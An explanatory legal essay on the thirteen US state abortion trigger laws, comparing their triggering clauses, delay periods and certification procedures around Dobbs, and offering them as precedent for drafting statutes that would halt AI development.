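# US State Abortion Trigger Laws as Dormant Legislation, and What They Show About Drafting AI Halt Statutes

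## What a trigger law is and which states had one

A trigger law is an enacted statute whose main provisions take effect only if a stated future event occurs. Until then the law is dormant, which means it is published in the code but prosecutors cannot bring charges under it. In the United States the term usually refers to the abortion bans that thirteen states passed between 2005 and March 2022, each to take effect if the states regained the power to prohibit abortion. The Supreme Court returned that power on 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A law that would halt specified AI development once a stated danger appears would have the same structure, and people drafting one have few precedents. The abortion bans are a good one because their thirteen differently worded conditions were met at about the same time, and officials, clinics and judges then had to apply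 them.

Three Supreme Court cases are the background to the condition. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Court held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion until the fetus is viable, or able to survive outside the womb. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept that right but let states regulate abortion before viability if the rules did not put an "undue burden" on the woman. *Dobbs*, a challenge to Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, overturned both. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *The Effect of the United States Supreme Court Restoring North Dakota's Authority* (2022) summarizes the ruling for legislators as holding that the Constitution confers no right to abortion and that the authority to regulate it returns to the people and their elected representatives.

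The Court announces and explains a decision in its opinion, and later sends the lower court a separate certified order, called the judgment. In *Dobbs*, the opinion came out on 24 June 2022 and the judgment followed on 26 July, 32 days later. In several states, the start date of the ban depended on which document counted as the trigger.

### Other laws that nobody can enforce yet

A pre-*Roe* ban is an abortion ban that a state passed before 1973 and never repealed. Legislators wrote it to take effect at once, and it stayed in force until *Roe* made it unenforceable. The ABA Journal's *What are abortion trigger laws, and where do they stand?* gives Wisconsin's 1849 law and Michigan's 1931 law as examples.

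Other bans, such as Mississippi's 15-week ban, were passed while *Roe* was in force and openly contradicted it. Such a law had an ordinary start date, opponents sued, and a judge issued an injunction, a court order forbidding officials to enforce it. A trigger law avoids this court fight while it is dormant because, as The New Republic pointed out in May 2022, officials can't enforce a law that hasn't taken effect, and opponents have nothing to challenge.

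A law that courts have blocked is easy to mistake for a trigger law. Mississippi voters adopted a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage in 2004 to take effect immediately, and it remained in force until federal courts blocked it. If the Supreme Court reversed its ruling on same-sex marriage, the ban would take effect again without any trigger in its text, as a pre-*Roe* ban would. The Conversation's *What triggers the 'trigger laws' that could ban abortions?*, by a legal scholar, nonetheless lists it as a trigger law.

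A law with a fixed future start date differs from a trigger law because the date is certain to arrive. South Dakota's code has both kinds in one section. The South Dakota Legislature's *Procurement of abortion prohibited* contains a 2005 ban that lay dormant for seventeen years pending an event that might never have happened, and an amended text with a start date of 1 July 2026. While the ban was dormant, publishers printed the condition in the section's heading, as in Justia's *Procurement of abortion prohibited* (2021), so that readers would not mistake the ban for law in force.

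States have also used trigger laws outside abortion. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and the federal government and the states share its cost. When states extended it to more adults under the Affordable Care Act, some legislators worried that the federal government would later cut its share. Illinois therefore passed a law in 2013 to leave the expansion if the federal contribution fell below 90% of the cost. Sriram, Sontag and colleagues (2022), in *What trigger laws tell us about abortion policy and politics*, counted nine states with such provisions, including Arizona, Arkansas, Indiana and Montana. These provisions depend on a number in a funding formula, so there is much less to dispute than when a law depends on the meaning of a court ruling. A 2023 Indianapolis ordinance against assault weapons is more like the abortion bans, because it will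 take effect only if Indiana repeals, or a court strikes down, the state law barring local gun rules.

### From Illinois in 1975 to Wyoming in 2022

Illinois had trigger language two years after *Roe*. Its Abortion Law of 1975 opened by declaring that if the Supreme Court ever reversed or modified *Roe*, the state's former policy of prohibiting abortion, except to save the mother's life, "shall be reinstated". This set a condition and a policy, but it is doubtful that it would have banned anything. Miller (2016), in *There's an automatic repealer in Illinois' abortion law*, reprinted views from a 1991 newspaper article in which the two sides largely agreed. Paul Linton, a lawyer for the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, said that abortion would stay legal because no Illinois statute made it generally criminal. Colleen Connell of the American Civil Liberties Union thought the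 language too vague to bind anyone, since it did not specify for doctors which acts were crimes. The legislature's own research unit had concluded in 1989 that a ban would require a new law.

That doubt did not reassure supporters of abortion rights after Donald Trump won the 2016 election. In WBEZ's *Legislators Push To Repeal State Law That Would Outlaw Abortion In Illinois*, state representative Sara Feigenholtz called the result "quite the clarion call" to strike the language. The repeal passed the House 62 to 55 and the Senate 33 to 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 40* (2017). A senator's motion to reconsider then held the bill back from May to late September. The governor signed it on 28 September 2017, and the repeal took effect on 1 January 2018, four and a half years before *Dobbs*. The declaration had stood for more than four decades but was never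 tested. A legislature can repeal a dormant law by ordinary majority, like any other law, and it has the strongest reason to try when the triggering event starts to look likely.

South Dakota passed the first of the thirteen bans in 2005. Its legislature meets in the winter, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor announced her retirement that July, so the timing does not quite fit The New Republic's account, which connects the ban with her retirement. Louisiana's law came after two new justices had joined the Court. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB33* (2006) lists the governor's signature on 17 June 2006 and an official effective date of 15 August. The act became part of Louisiana law in August, but under the text of the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 33* (2006), the ban itself would begin only on a Supreme Court decision reversing *Roe*, in whole or in part, or on a constitutional amendment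 to the same effect.

Mississippi and North Dakota followed in 2007. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1466* (2007) passed the House by 68 votes to 24 and the Senate by 29 to 16. Its trigger had two steps. The attorney general had to advise the legislative council, a committee of legislators, that the courts would probably uphold the ban, and the council then had to approve that recommendation by motion. In 2019, legislators replaced this procedure with certification by the attorney general alone.

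States then stopped enacting trigger laws for over a decade because the Court still lacked five votes to overturn *Roe*. In 2017, Linton reviewed the statutes of all fifty states in *Overruling Roe v. Wade* and found trigger laws only in Louisiana, Mississippi, North Dakota and South Dakota. The Chicago Tribune's *States prepare trigger laws* had counted seven in June 2006, probably by including declarations like Illinois's, though legal experts doubted that the older ones would ban anything immediately. Linton concluded that overruling *Roe* would leave at most eleven states with enforceable bans on most abortions.

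That forecast was soon outdated. Justice Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote, retired in 2018, and Brett Kavanaugh took his seat. Arkansas, Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee passed trigger laws in 2019, Idaho and Utah in 2020, and Oklahoma and Texas in 2021. Wyoming passed the last one in March 2022, after the Court had heard *Dobbs*.

### Why pass a ban that could not yet operate

Trigger laws partly filled a gap in the older law. Linton's survey shows that nine of the thirteen states with trigger laws had expressly repealed their pre-*Roe* bans, most of them in the 1970s: Idaho, Kentucky, Louisiana, Missouri, North Dakota, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming. A later Supreme Court ruling does not revive an expressly repealed statute, so the fall of *Roe* would not have brought those bans back. Arkansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and Texas still had theirs, and so ended up with two or more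 bans on the same conduct.

A legislature could also have waited to pass a ban until it had the power. North Dakota's senators considered a similar approach in 2007. They rewrote House Bill No. 1466 so that the attorney general would notify the legislative council of a ruling that allowed tighter restrictions, and the legislature would then meet in special session. The final act replaced the special session with a dormant ban. This let legislators use the votes they had in 2007, but they risked writing a ban that would not fit the eventual ruling.

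Cost was also a reason to choose a trigger law, because a ban in open conflict with *Roe* led to a lawsuit that the state would almost certainly lose and have to pay for. South Dakota tried both methods within a year, passing a trigger law in 2005 and an outright ban in February 2006. The ban's stated purpose was to get the Supreme Court to reconsider *Roe*. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a statewide vote, and voters rejected the ban that November, but the trigger law stayed in the state code.

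Legislators were also addressing the Supreme Court. As introduced, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Arkansas Human Life Protection Act* (2019) has a finding in which the state "urgently pleads" with the justices to overturn *Roe*. According to News From The States, Steve Scalise, then a member of the Louisiana House, said in the 2006 debate that he hoped the Court would "change its mind".

*The New Republic* called the laws semi-symbolic gestures, drafted to give a movement a sense of momentum, with ambiguities that would cause trouble once the laws took effect. Its writer opposed the bans, and the Arkansas findings, which speak of abolishing abortion and protecting unborn children, seem sincere. The complaint about readiness has better support. Before the ruling, *Business Insider* reporters asked officials in all thirteen states how they planned to implement the bans. Only one agency, in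 one state, supplied written plans, according to the article in *The Conversation*. It seems that a legislature can sincerely want a law to take effect without putting anyone in charge of preparing for it.

### The thirteen laws compared

Some of the thirteen laws required certification, a formal statement by a named official that the triggering event had occurred. The others had a self-executing trigger, which takes effect when the event occurs, without any official declaring it. Several also had a delay period, the days between the event or certification and the start of the ban. In the table, "amendment" means a change to the US Constitution that lets states prohibit abortion.

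| State | Year passed | Triggering event | Certifier | Delay period | Ban first took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2019 | *Roe* overruled, or amendment | Attorney general | None | 24 June 2022 |
| Idaho | 2020 | Judgment restoring states' power to ban, or amendment | None | 30 days | 25 August 2022 |
| Kentucky | 2019 | Decision reversing *Roe*, or amendment | None | None | 24 June 2022 |
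| Louisiana | 2006 | Decision reversing *Roe*, or amendment | None | None | 24 June 2022 |
| Mississippi | 2007 | *Roe* overruled and ban likely to be upheld | Attorney general | 10 days from publication | 7 July 2022 |
| Missouri | 2019 | *Roe* overruled, or amendment | Attorney general, governor or legislature | None | 24 June 2022 |
| North Dakota | 2007 (trigger rewritten 2019) | Judgment restoring states' power to ban, or amendment | Attorney general, for a judgment only | 30 days | Never |
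| Oklahoma | 2021 | *Roe* overruled, or amendment | Attorney general | None | 24 June 2022 |
| South Dakota | 2005 | Court recognizes states' power to ban at all stages | None | None | 24 June 2022 |
| Tennessee | 2019 | Judgment overruling *Roe*, or amendment | None | 30 days | 25 August 2022 |
| Texas | 2021 | Judgment overruling *Roe* or restoring states' power to ban, or amendment | None | 30 days | 25 August 2022 |
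| Utah | 2020 | Binding court ruling that a state may ban | Legislature's general counsel | None | 24 June 2022 |
| Wyoming | 2022 | *Roe* overruled so as to permit the ban | Governor, after attorney general's review | 5 days | 27 July 2022 |

Seven of the thirteen laws needed a certification and six did not. Press lists from the summer of 2022 differ on this, partly because of Tennessee. Its attorney general had to notify the commission that publishes the state code, and the ABA Journal counted the thirty days from that notice, but under the statute they run from the Supreme Court's judgment. Sriram and colleagues wrote that most of the bans required certification. That is correct by a margin of one state, but their two examples were Tennessee and Texas, where the ban needed none. The ABA Journal also counted the thirty days in Idaho and Texas from the Court's decision in June, which would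 have put both bans in force a month too early.

Requiring an official to certify a ban did not necessarily delay it. Arkansas, Missouri, Oklahoma and Utah all required certification, and all four had a ban in effect on the day of the opinion, as did the self-executing states of Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota. Rapert (2022), in *Statement of Senator Jason Rapert regarding Supreme Court's overturning of Roe*, says the Arkansas ban took effect at about 2:17 that afternoon. Within a week, however, state judges had halted the bans in Louisiana, Utah and Kentucky. In Wyoming, a judge blocked the ban on the day it took effect.

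North Dakota's trigger ban never took effect. The attorney general, Drew Wrigley, certified the *Dobbs* ruling on 28 June 2022, which set the ban to start on 28 July. A judge held that the certification was premature because the US Supreme Court had not yet issued its judgment, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge puts hold on North Dakota trigger law banning abortion*. Wrigley certified again, and Bloomberg Law gave the new start date as 26 August. The same judge blocked the ban before then while a challenge under the state constitution went ahead, and the North Dakota Supreme Court left the injunction in place in 2023. The legislature replaced the trigger law that spring, sixteen years after passing it.

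## How the statutes defined the triggering event

The legislators who wrote the trigger laws had to describe a future court ruling without knowing which case would produce it or how much of *Roe* would survive. The *Dobbs* majority overruled *Roe* outright, which the legal scholar in The Conversation thought left very little ambiguity about whether the triggering events had occurred. In late 2020, when ten states had trigger laws, Route Fifty's *'Trigger Laws' in Some States Would Ban Abortion Immediately* reported that most experts thought the Court was more likely to cut back abortion rights piece by piece than to overrule *Roe* outright. After a narrower ruling, some of the bans would have stayed dormant, and others would have led to litigation over the meaning of a few words.

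### Five kinds of event

A week after the Supreme Court heard *Dobbs* in December 2021, Hazzard (2021), a lawyer with the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life, reprinted the clauses that would bring the twelve trigger laws then on the books into effect. *Twelve States are Poised to End Abortion This Summer. Here's How* found that the states had chosen quite different triggering events. With Wyoming's later clause, the thirteen clauses fall into five groups.

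| What has to happen | States | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court overrules *Roe* and so restores state power | Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Wyoming | "reverses, in whole or in part, Roe v. Wade" (Kentucky, Louisiana) |
| The Supreme Court recognizes complete state power | South Dakota | "authority to prohibit abortion at all stages of pregnancy" |
| The Supreme Court issues a judgment that restores state power | Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee, Texas | "issuance of a United States Supreme Court judgment" (Texas) |
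| A court with authority over the state holds that a state may ban abortion | Utah | "a court of binding authority has held" |
| The Supreme Court overrules *Roe*, and the ban would probably survive a challenge | Mississippi, Missouri | "reasonably probable" |

Louisiana's 2006 clause and Kentucky's 2019 clause are almost identical. Under both, the ban takes effect when any Supreme Court decision reverses *Roe* in whole or in part, "thereby" restoring the state's authority to prohibit abortion. Arkansas and Oklahoma referred instead to the "central holding" of *Roe*, the Court's term in *Casey* for the rule that a state may not ban non-therapeutic abortions before viability. Arkansas's clause covers a ruling that overturns this holding "in whole or in part", and Oklahoma's omits that phrase. Wyoming's governor could act if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* or issued a comparable decision.

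South Dakota's clause describes the power its drafters wanted the state to have and does not mention *Roe*, so it would not have mattered whether the justices overruled *Roe*, narrowed it until it had no effect or stopped following it.

Four states tied their bans to the Court's judgment rather than its opinion. The clause in Texas's *H.B. No. 1280* requires a judgment "in a decision overruling, wholly or partly," *Roe*. Tennessee's refers to "a judgment overruling" *Roe*, which is looser, since a judgment only resolves the case between the parties and the justices overrule precedents in their opinions. Even specialists confused the two documents. A July 2022 guide from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) gave an "opinion" as Idaho's triggering event. The law firm Reed Smith's *Supreme Court judgment triggers abortion bans in states, legislative action in others* (2022)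 correctly counted Idaho's thirty days from the judgment.

Utah's ban depended on a holding, the part of a ruling that decides the case and binds later courts. A "court of binding authority", which the act defines to include the US Supreme Court but does not limit to it, had to hold that a state may prohibit abortion "at any time during the gestational period", subject to the act's exceptions. "At any time" has to mean "at every stage". If it meant "at some time", the condition would have been true on the day the act passed, because *Roe* already let states ban most abortions late in pregnancy. In *Dobbs*, the majority upheld a 15-week law on the ground that the Constitution contains no right to abortion at any stage, so the objection that the justices did not need to decide anything about week six is weak.

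Mississippi required findings that the Supreme Court had overruled *Roe* and that it was "reasonably probable" that the court would uphold the ban. North Dakota's original trigger of 2007 relied on a similar prediction. Requiring this prediction protects the state from starting to enforce a ban that is bound to lose in court. But competent lawyers can disagree about a probability. Also, "the court" in Mississippi's clause most naturally means the US Supreme Court, and on that reading nobody had to consider whether the ban would survive under Mississippi's own constitution.

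Most legislatures also listed a constitutional amendment as a second way for states to regain the power, and Missouri accepted an act of Congress too. Mississippi, South Dakota, Utah and Wyoming listed neither. In South Dakota and Utah, an amendment would have triggered the ban only after a court had applied it. In Mississippi, an amendment might not have triggered the ban at all, because it can make *Roe* obsolete without the Supreme Court overruling anything. Texas had the broadest list, which also included any other Supreme Court judgment that recognizes, "wholly or partly", the authority of states to prohibit abortion. Texas did not need this catch-all. Texas State Law Library's *Does Texas have trigger laws related to abortion?* attributes the start of the ban to the *Dobbs* judgment of July 2022.

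### "In whole or in part", "thereby" and "to the extent permitted"

Much of the uncertainty in the clauses comes from three short phrases. One of them, "in whole or in part," lets a ban take effect even if the justices left part of *Roe* in place. Courts often narrow a precedent over several cases without saying they have overruled it. Under a clause without these words, such as Oklahoma's or Mississippi's, challengers could argue after each case that *Roe* survived.

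It is hard to decide what counts as a part of *Roe*. *Casey* had already removed one in 1992, when it replaced the trimester rules with the undue burden test. Texas and Tennessee allowed for this by measuring any change from *Roe* "as modified by" *Casey*. Louisiana's 2006 text has no such baseline. Small changes are also hard to classify. In 2020, a case on its way to the Supreme Court concerned a Louisiana law against abortions after a diagnosis of Down syndrome. A ruling for the state would have narrowed *Roe*, but it would be strange if a decision about one reason for abortion brought a ban on nearly all abortions into effect.

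On one reading, "thereby" guards against that result, because the reversal must itself restore the state's authority to prohibit abortion. A state's lawyer could answer that the word only describes what legislators assumed would follow from any reversal and adds no separate test. The text also leaves unclear how much authority must be restored. States could already ban most abortions after viability, so the clause must require more than that, but it could mean authority over every abortion or just over more abortions than before.

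Other drafters had avoided this problem by specifying the stage of pregnancy. South Dakota added "at all stages of pregnancy". An Idaho act of 1973, which Hazzard mistook for the state's current trigger, was to take effect only if *Roe*'s fall let states protect fetuses "before the twenty-fifth week of pregnancy". A week number is much easier to check against a ruling than a general reference to authority.

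Challengers in Louisiana could also have pointed to the placement of "in part". The Louisiana Legislature attached the phrase to the reversal of *Roe* in the paragraph about court decisions, but to the restoration of authority in the next paragraph, about constitutional amendments. An amendment that restored only some authority would therefore clearly count, but the text is less clear about a court decision that did the same. Judges tend to assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. Kentucky's clause has the same mismatch.

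Only Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas used the phrase "to the extent permitted", which lets a ban take effect in part if a ruling gives the state only part of the power it needs. Supporters of the Texas bill understood it this way. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops' *Human Life Protection Act* (2021) described a ban that would start "when and to the extent that" the Court reversed its precedents. Joe Pojman, the director of Texas Alliance for Life, told The New American that the act would apply wherever the Court drew the line, "whether at 15 weeks, six weeks, or at conception".

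The limit of such a partial ban would appear nowhere in the statute. Louisiana's act forbids ending a pregnancy from fertilization onward and sets no limit in weeks, so after a partial ruling a doctor would have to work out the limit from the Supreme Court's opinion and could face up to ten years in prison for getting it wrong. June Medical Services, which runs a clinic in Shreveport, made a similar complaint even after *Dobbs*. Its *Verified Petition for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary and Permanent Injunction* argued that an ordinary citizen would first have to determine "the extent" of the state's power and then match it to one of several dormant bans.

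The best reply is that courts routinely trim laws this way. Louisiana's act has a severability clause, which preserves the valid applications if a court strikes down others. But severability takes effect only after a judge has publicly ruled on which applications are valid, whereas "to the extent permitted" takes effect immediately, before any judge has considered the matter. The act uses the same technique more safely in its Medicaid provision, which tracks the federal rules on when states must pay for abortions, because those rules list the circumstances and an official can look them up.

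Missouri's clause has a similar phrase with the opposite effect. The ruling must restore the state's authority "to the extent set forth in this section", so the restored authority must be as broad as the ban. After a narrower ruling, Missouri's ban would stay dormant, while Louisiana's would apply only as far as the ruling allowed.

### If the Court had upheld only the 15-week limit

Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the majority that Mississippi could ban most abortions after 15 weeks, but he did not vote to overturn *Roe* completely. His separate opinion, which no other justice joined, would have discarded the viability rule and left open whether to reject the right to abortion altogether. If four justices had joined it, states could have banned abortion after 15 weeks but would have known little about how much earlier they could ban it. Hazzard had asked in advance whether a ruling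 like this would count as a trigger, and the answer depends on the state.

Louisiana's clause would have led to litigation at once. The state could have argued that the viability rule was the central holding of *Roe*, so discarding it reversed *Roe* in part. On that reading, Louisiana could prohibit abortions that it previously had to allow, and its ban would apply from 15 weeks, "to the extent permitted". Clinics would have replied that most abortions take place before 15 weeks, that the power to ban the rest is not "the authority to prohibit abortion", and that the text of the ban contains no 15-week limit. The state seems to have the stronger argument about *Roe*, and the clinics the stronger one about fair notice to doctors, so a judge might well have blocked the ban while deciding the case. Louisiana's legislators seem to have noticed the weakness in the wording, since an act that became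 law six days before *Dobbs* changed "prohibit" to "prohibit or limit".

The Texas ban would probably have taken effect in part, thirty days after the judgment. Even if the challengers showed that the Court had not overruled *Roe*, the state could rely on the catch-all, because a decision upholding a 15-week ban recognizes, at least "partly", the authority of states to prohibit abortion. The words "to the extent permitted" would then limit the ban to abortions after 15 weeks. Doctors would face the same problem of notice as in Louisiana, but the argument over whether the triggering event had occurred would be much shorter.

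Route Fifty's reporter had reached a different conclusion in 2020, writing that a ruling short of overturning *Roe* likely wouldn't trigger a ban, even in states whose laws covered a reversal "in whole or in part". She expected legislatures to pass new restrictions based on a narrow ruling. Her view fits the older clauses better than the Texas clause, which had not yet been passed. It also fits Tennessee's clause, which depends on a judgment, like the Texas clause, but lacks the catch-all and the phrase "to the extent permitted". A Tennessee court would have had to choose between a complete ban, which the surviving part of *Roe* would forbid, and no ban.

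If the ruling had said only that states may prohibit abortion from 15 weeks, South Dakota's ban would not have taken effect. There is little room for dispute, because such a ruling does not recognize authority "at all stages of pregnancy". Utah's ban would also have stayed dormant, because no court would have held that a state may ban abortion throughout pregnancy.

After a partial ruling, Mississippi would have won its case but been unable to use its trigger law. Its clause requires the Court to have overruled *Roe*, without adding "in part", so a partial ruling fails that test. Whether the attorney general could have predicted that the ban would be upheld is a harder question. An attorney general might have believed that justices who had just abandoned the viability rule would soon uphold a complete ban, and the phrase "reasonably probable" does not rule out such a forecast. Missouri's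 clause covers a partial overruling, so an optimistic official there would have had more room to declare the law triggered, but the requirement that the restored power be as broad as the ban should have kept the law dormant.

A legislature that wants its law to respond to a partial event therefore has to write both a condition that a partial event can meet and text that specifies what the law then forbids. Texas came close to writing such a condition, but none of the three states that used "to the extent permitted" specified in its trigger law what would be forbidden after a partial event.

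### Idaho's second trigger and a case from Georgia

A legislature can also make its law depend on a lawsuit in which the state has no part. The Idaho Legislature's *Fetal Heartbeat Preborn Child Protection Act* (2021), a so-called heartbeat ban, covered abortions once an ultrasound can detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks. Its criminal penalties begin thirty days after "the issuance of the judgment" in any federal appeals court case that upholds a heartbeat ban as consistent with the US Constitution. Idaho's main ban, from the year before, depended on a Supreme Court judgment.

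Idaho's clause had its first test within months. In September 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, refused to block that state's heartbeat law. According to the Associated Press' *Appeals court ruling nearly triggers Idaho abortion law*, this did not trigger Idaho's law because the judges had let the Texas law take effect without ruling on its constitutionality. The clause worked well here because its drafters had required a court to uphold a ban on constitutional grounds, which excluded a procedural order that only let a ban take effect.

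The choice of court was riskier because Idaho is in the Ninth Circuit, and decisions from other circuits do not bind judges there. If another appeals court had upheld a heartbeat ban while *Roe* was still in force, Idaho's penalties would have begun when a federal judge in Idaho would almost certainly have blocked them. Supporters may not have minded, as they had told reporters that they wanted a challenge in the Ninth Circuit and then a Supreme Court decision. The trigger made sense as a way to start a lawsuit, but it was a poor test of whether Idaho had the power to enforce its ban. A 2019 North Dakota ban on one abortion procedure was more cautious, since it could be triggered only by a ruling from the Supreme Court or the Eighth Circuit, which covers North Dakota. Louisiana's six-week ban likewise depended on its own circuit's ruling on a Mississippi law.

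Idaho's triggering event came on 20 July 2022, in a case from Georgia. Georgia had passed a heartbeat ban in 2019, and a trial judge had blocked it under *Roe*. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Georgia, put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs*. After that decision, the challengers conceded that they could no longer attack the ban itself. In *SisterSong Women of Color Reproductive Justice Collective v. Governor*, Pryor (2022) wrote for a panel that upheld the ban. Most of the opinion dealt with a different dispute, over Georgia's definition of an unborn child as a "natural person". Idaho's legislators had written a trigger that did not require *Roe* to be overturned, but it was met only because the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe*.

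One could quibble over whether *SisterSong* met the clause, which requires a decision upholding a ban on abortion "because a detectable heartbeat is present". The Georgia case qualifies if those words explain why the ban applies, but not if they explain why the court upholds it, since Pryor's reasoning would have supported a ban at any stage of pregnancy. The first reading is better because the clause separately gives the required reason for upholding the ban, that it does not violate the Constitution.

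The date was harder to settle. Thirty days from 20 July is 19 August, and Idaho's main ban was due on 25 August. Nobody had to announce that the heartbeat trigger had been met, and lawyers were cautious about it. Reed Smith called 19 August one interpretation. Five days after the Georgia ruling, the challengers told the Idaho Supreme Court in Planned Parenthood's *Petitioners' Brief in Support of Verified Petition for Writ of Prohibition* (2022) that the event "may have come to pass".

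They also argued that the clause was too vague to enforce, because federal appeals courts do not "issue" judgments. Under the federal rules, the clerk enters a judgment, and the court later issues a mandate, which sends the case back to the trial court. If "issuance" meant the mandate, the thirty days had not begun. ACLU of Georgia (2022) gave the normal wait for a mandate as 28 days, which would have moved the start of Idaho's penalties to about 16 September, three weeks after the main ban. In Georgia, however, the Eleventh Circuit let the ban take effect on the day of its opinion, without waiting for its mandate or a request from the state. The argument about Idaho's wording was reasonable, and drafters could have avoided it by naming the document that appeals courts produce.

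The Idaho Supreme Court did not adopt it. In a 12 August opinion refusing to delay the main ban, the majority wrote that the state could enforce the heartbeat ban criminally from 19 August, as States Newsroom's *Idaho Supreme Court allows trigger law banning nearly all abortions* (2022) reported. The state code now lists that date too. The legislature had provided that the main ban would supersede the heartbeat penalties once both were enforceable, so the heartbeat penalties applied on their own for six days.

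## Who had to certify that the event had happened

In seven of the thirteen states, the ban could not start after the Supreme Court's ruling until a named official declared that the triggering event had occurred. A judge later held that North Dakota's attorney general had done so too early. Officials in the other six states certified the event between 24 June and 22 July 2022, and most of their statutes gave them few instructions.

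| State | Required finding | Recipient | Deadline | Certified in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Supreme Court overruled *Roe*'s central holding, restoring the power to ban | Not specified | None | 24 June, about 2:17 p.m. |
| Mississippi | Court overruled *Roe* and would probably uphold the ban | Public, through the state's Administrative Bulletin | None | 27 June, morning |
| Missouri | Court overruled *Roe* and would probably uphold the ban | Revisor of statutes | None | 24 June, morning |
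| Oklahoma | Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey*, so the state may enforce a ban | Not specified | None | 24 June, morning |
| Utah | A binding court held that a state may ban abortion at any time in pregnancy | Legislative Management Committee | None | 24 June, by email |
| Wyoming | The Court's decision authorizes enforcement of the ban | Attorney general to governor, then governor to secretary of state | 30 days for the attorney general, none for the governor | Report 21 July, certification 22 July |

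### Four certifications on the day of the opinion

Arkansas had the least detailed procedure. Its ban took effect "on and after the certification of the Attorney General", and the clause did not specify a form, a recipient or a deadline. Attorney General Leslie Rutledge certified at a news conference. Legislators attended, and Rutledge described officially ending abortion in the state as "my greatest honor", according to KASU's *Arkansas AG Rutledge certifies trigger law allowing enforcement of abortion ban* (2022). The governor had no role in the certification, but he said he would direct the health department to inspect clinics for compliance.

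Oklahoma's attorney general, John O'Connor, had certified that morning, under a clause that legislators had rewritten earlier in the year. The Oklahoma Legislature (2022) added the words "in whole or in part" to the 2021 version and tied the test to whether the state could enforce its 1910 abortion ban. O'Connor's letter, *Certification of the Supreme Court of the United States overruling Roe* (Oklahoma Attorney General, 2022), follows the new clause closely. He addressed it to the governor, the secretary of state and the leaders of both legislative chambers, and marked it for publication. In it, he also notified prosecutors and investigators across the state that they could enforce the 1910 ban immediately.

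Missouri's ban could take effect in any of three ways: an opinion by the attorney general, a proclamation by the governor, or a resolution passed by both chambers of the legislature. Each had to notify the revisor of statutes, who publishes the state code. The attorney general and the governor both acted on 24 June. Attorney General Eric Schmitt said that his opinion had made Missouri the first state to end abortion after the ruling (Sun Times News, *Missouri Attorney General Eric Schmitt comments following SCOTUS opinion*). The governor's office credited the governor's proclamation with giving the law effect (Missouri Governor's Office, *Governor Parson Signs Proclamation to End Elective Abortions in Missouri*, 2022). Nobody had to settle which document had put the ban into effect, since both bore the same date, and the revisor's note lists both (Missouri Revised Statutes, *Right to Life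 of the Unborn Child Act*, 2023).

Some Missouri legislators wanted to use the third route before the Court had ruled. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 37* proposed that the legislature give its notice in advance, to take effect when the Court issued a *Dobbs* opinion overruling *Roe*. This would have turned a certification into a self-executing trigger. The proposal fits the statute awkwardly because the notice must declare that the Court "has overruled" *Roe*, which a legislature cannot truthfully do beforehand. The revisor's note does not mention the resolution.

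Utah had the legislature's general counsel, an unelected lawyer, certify that the condition had been met. The general counsel, John Fellows, did so in an email to a committee of legislative leaders, and the Utah Senate published the email as *SB 174 and HB 166 Now in Effect*. He quoted the condition, explained why the Supreme Court was a "court of binding authority", summarized the holding and concluded that the ban was in effect "at the time that this email was sent". The text does not give an hour, so a doctor would have needed the email's time stamp to know exactly when the ban began.

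### Mississippi's bulletin and Wyoming's two steps

In Mississippi, the ban would take effect ten days after the attorney general, Lynn Fitch, published her findings in the Administrative Bulletin, where state agencies post their rules. She acted on Monday 27 June, the next working day after the ruling. In a one-page letter to the secretary of state, Fitch (2022) found that the Court had overruled *Roe* and that it would probably uphold the ban. Agency rule filings normally allow for a public hearing, but Fitch wrote that one was not appropriate because the 2007 act required the posting. The ten days therefore gave clinics and patients some warning but no formal opportunity to contest her findings.

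Wyoming gave the legal analysis to the attorney general and the decision to start the ban to the governor. *Enrolled Act No. 57, House of Representatives* (Wyoming Legislature, 2022) requires the attorney general to review any final Supreme Court decision on abortion and report within 30 days to the governor and a legislative committee. The governor "may, if applicable, certify" the result to the secretary of state, who must immediately publish the start date online. The ban begins after five days, which one section of the act counts from the governor's certification and another from the secretary of state's receipt of it. The two start dates would differ if the certification arrived late.

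Attorney General Bridget Hill took 27 of her 30 days. Hill and Jerde (2022) completed her report, *2022 House Enrolled Act 57 (HB0092)*, on 21 July. It is two pages long and consists mostly of quotations from the statute and from *Dobbs*. They did not explain the timing. One possible reason is the word "final" in the statute, because the losing side had 25 days to ask the Supreme Court to rehear the case, which ended on 19 July. The 30-day limit may also simply have encouraged the office to take about 30 days. Until Hill reported, there was "much speculation" about the law's start date, according to *AG authorizes trigger law's use* (Northern Wyoming Daily News, 2022).

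Governor Mark Gordon certified the ban the next day. McFarland (2022) reported in *Abortion Illegal In Wyoming* that the law gave the governor up to five days to do this, but the act contains no such limit, and its only five-day period is the delay after certification. The secretary of state then announced that the ban would take effect on 27 July.

### Certifying a fact and certifying a forecast

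How much discretion certification leaves an official depends on what the official has to find. Officials have the least discretion when they certify a plain fact. North Dakota's attorney general, for example, had to certify, among other things, that the Supreme Court had issued a judgment, which anyone can check against the Court's records. According to the North Dakota Legislature's code, another state law, unrelated to abortion, took effect once the secretary of state certified that the necessary rules and computer systems were ready. Requiring certification makes sense in such a case because the official knows something the public doesn't.

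A Supreme Court opinion is public, so a certifier only interprets it. In Arkansas and Oklahoma, the attorney general had to decide whether the Court had overruled *Roe*. This was easy after *Dobbs*. If the justices had upheld only Mississippi's 15-week limit, however, the same clauses would have left each attorney general alone to decide, at least initially, whether a partial ruling was enough to trigger the ban.

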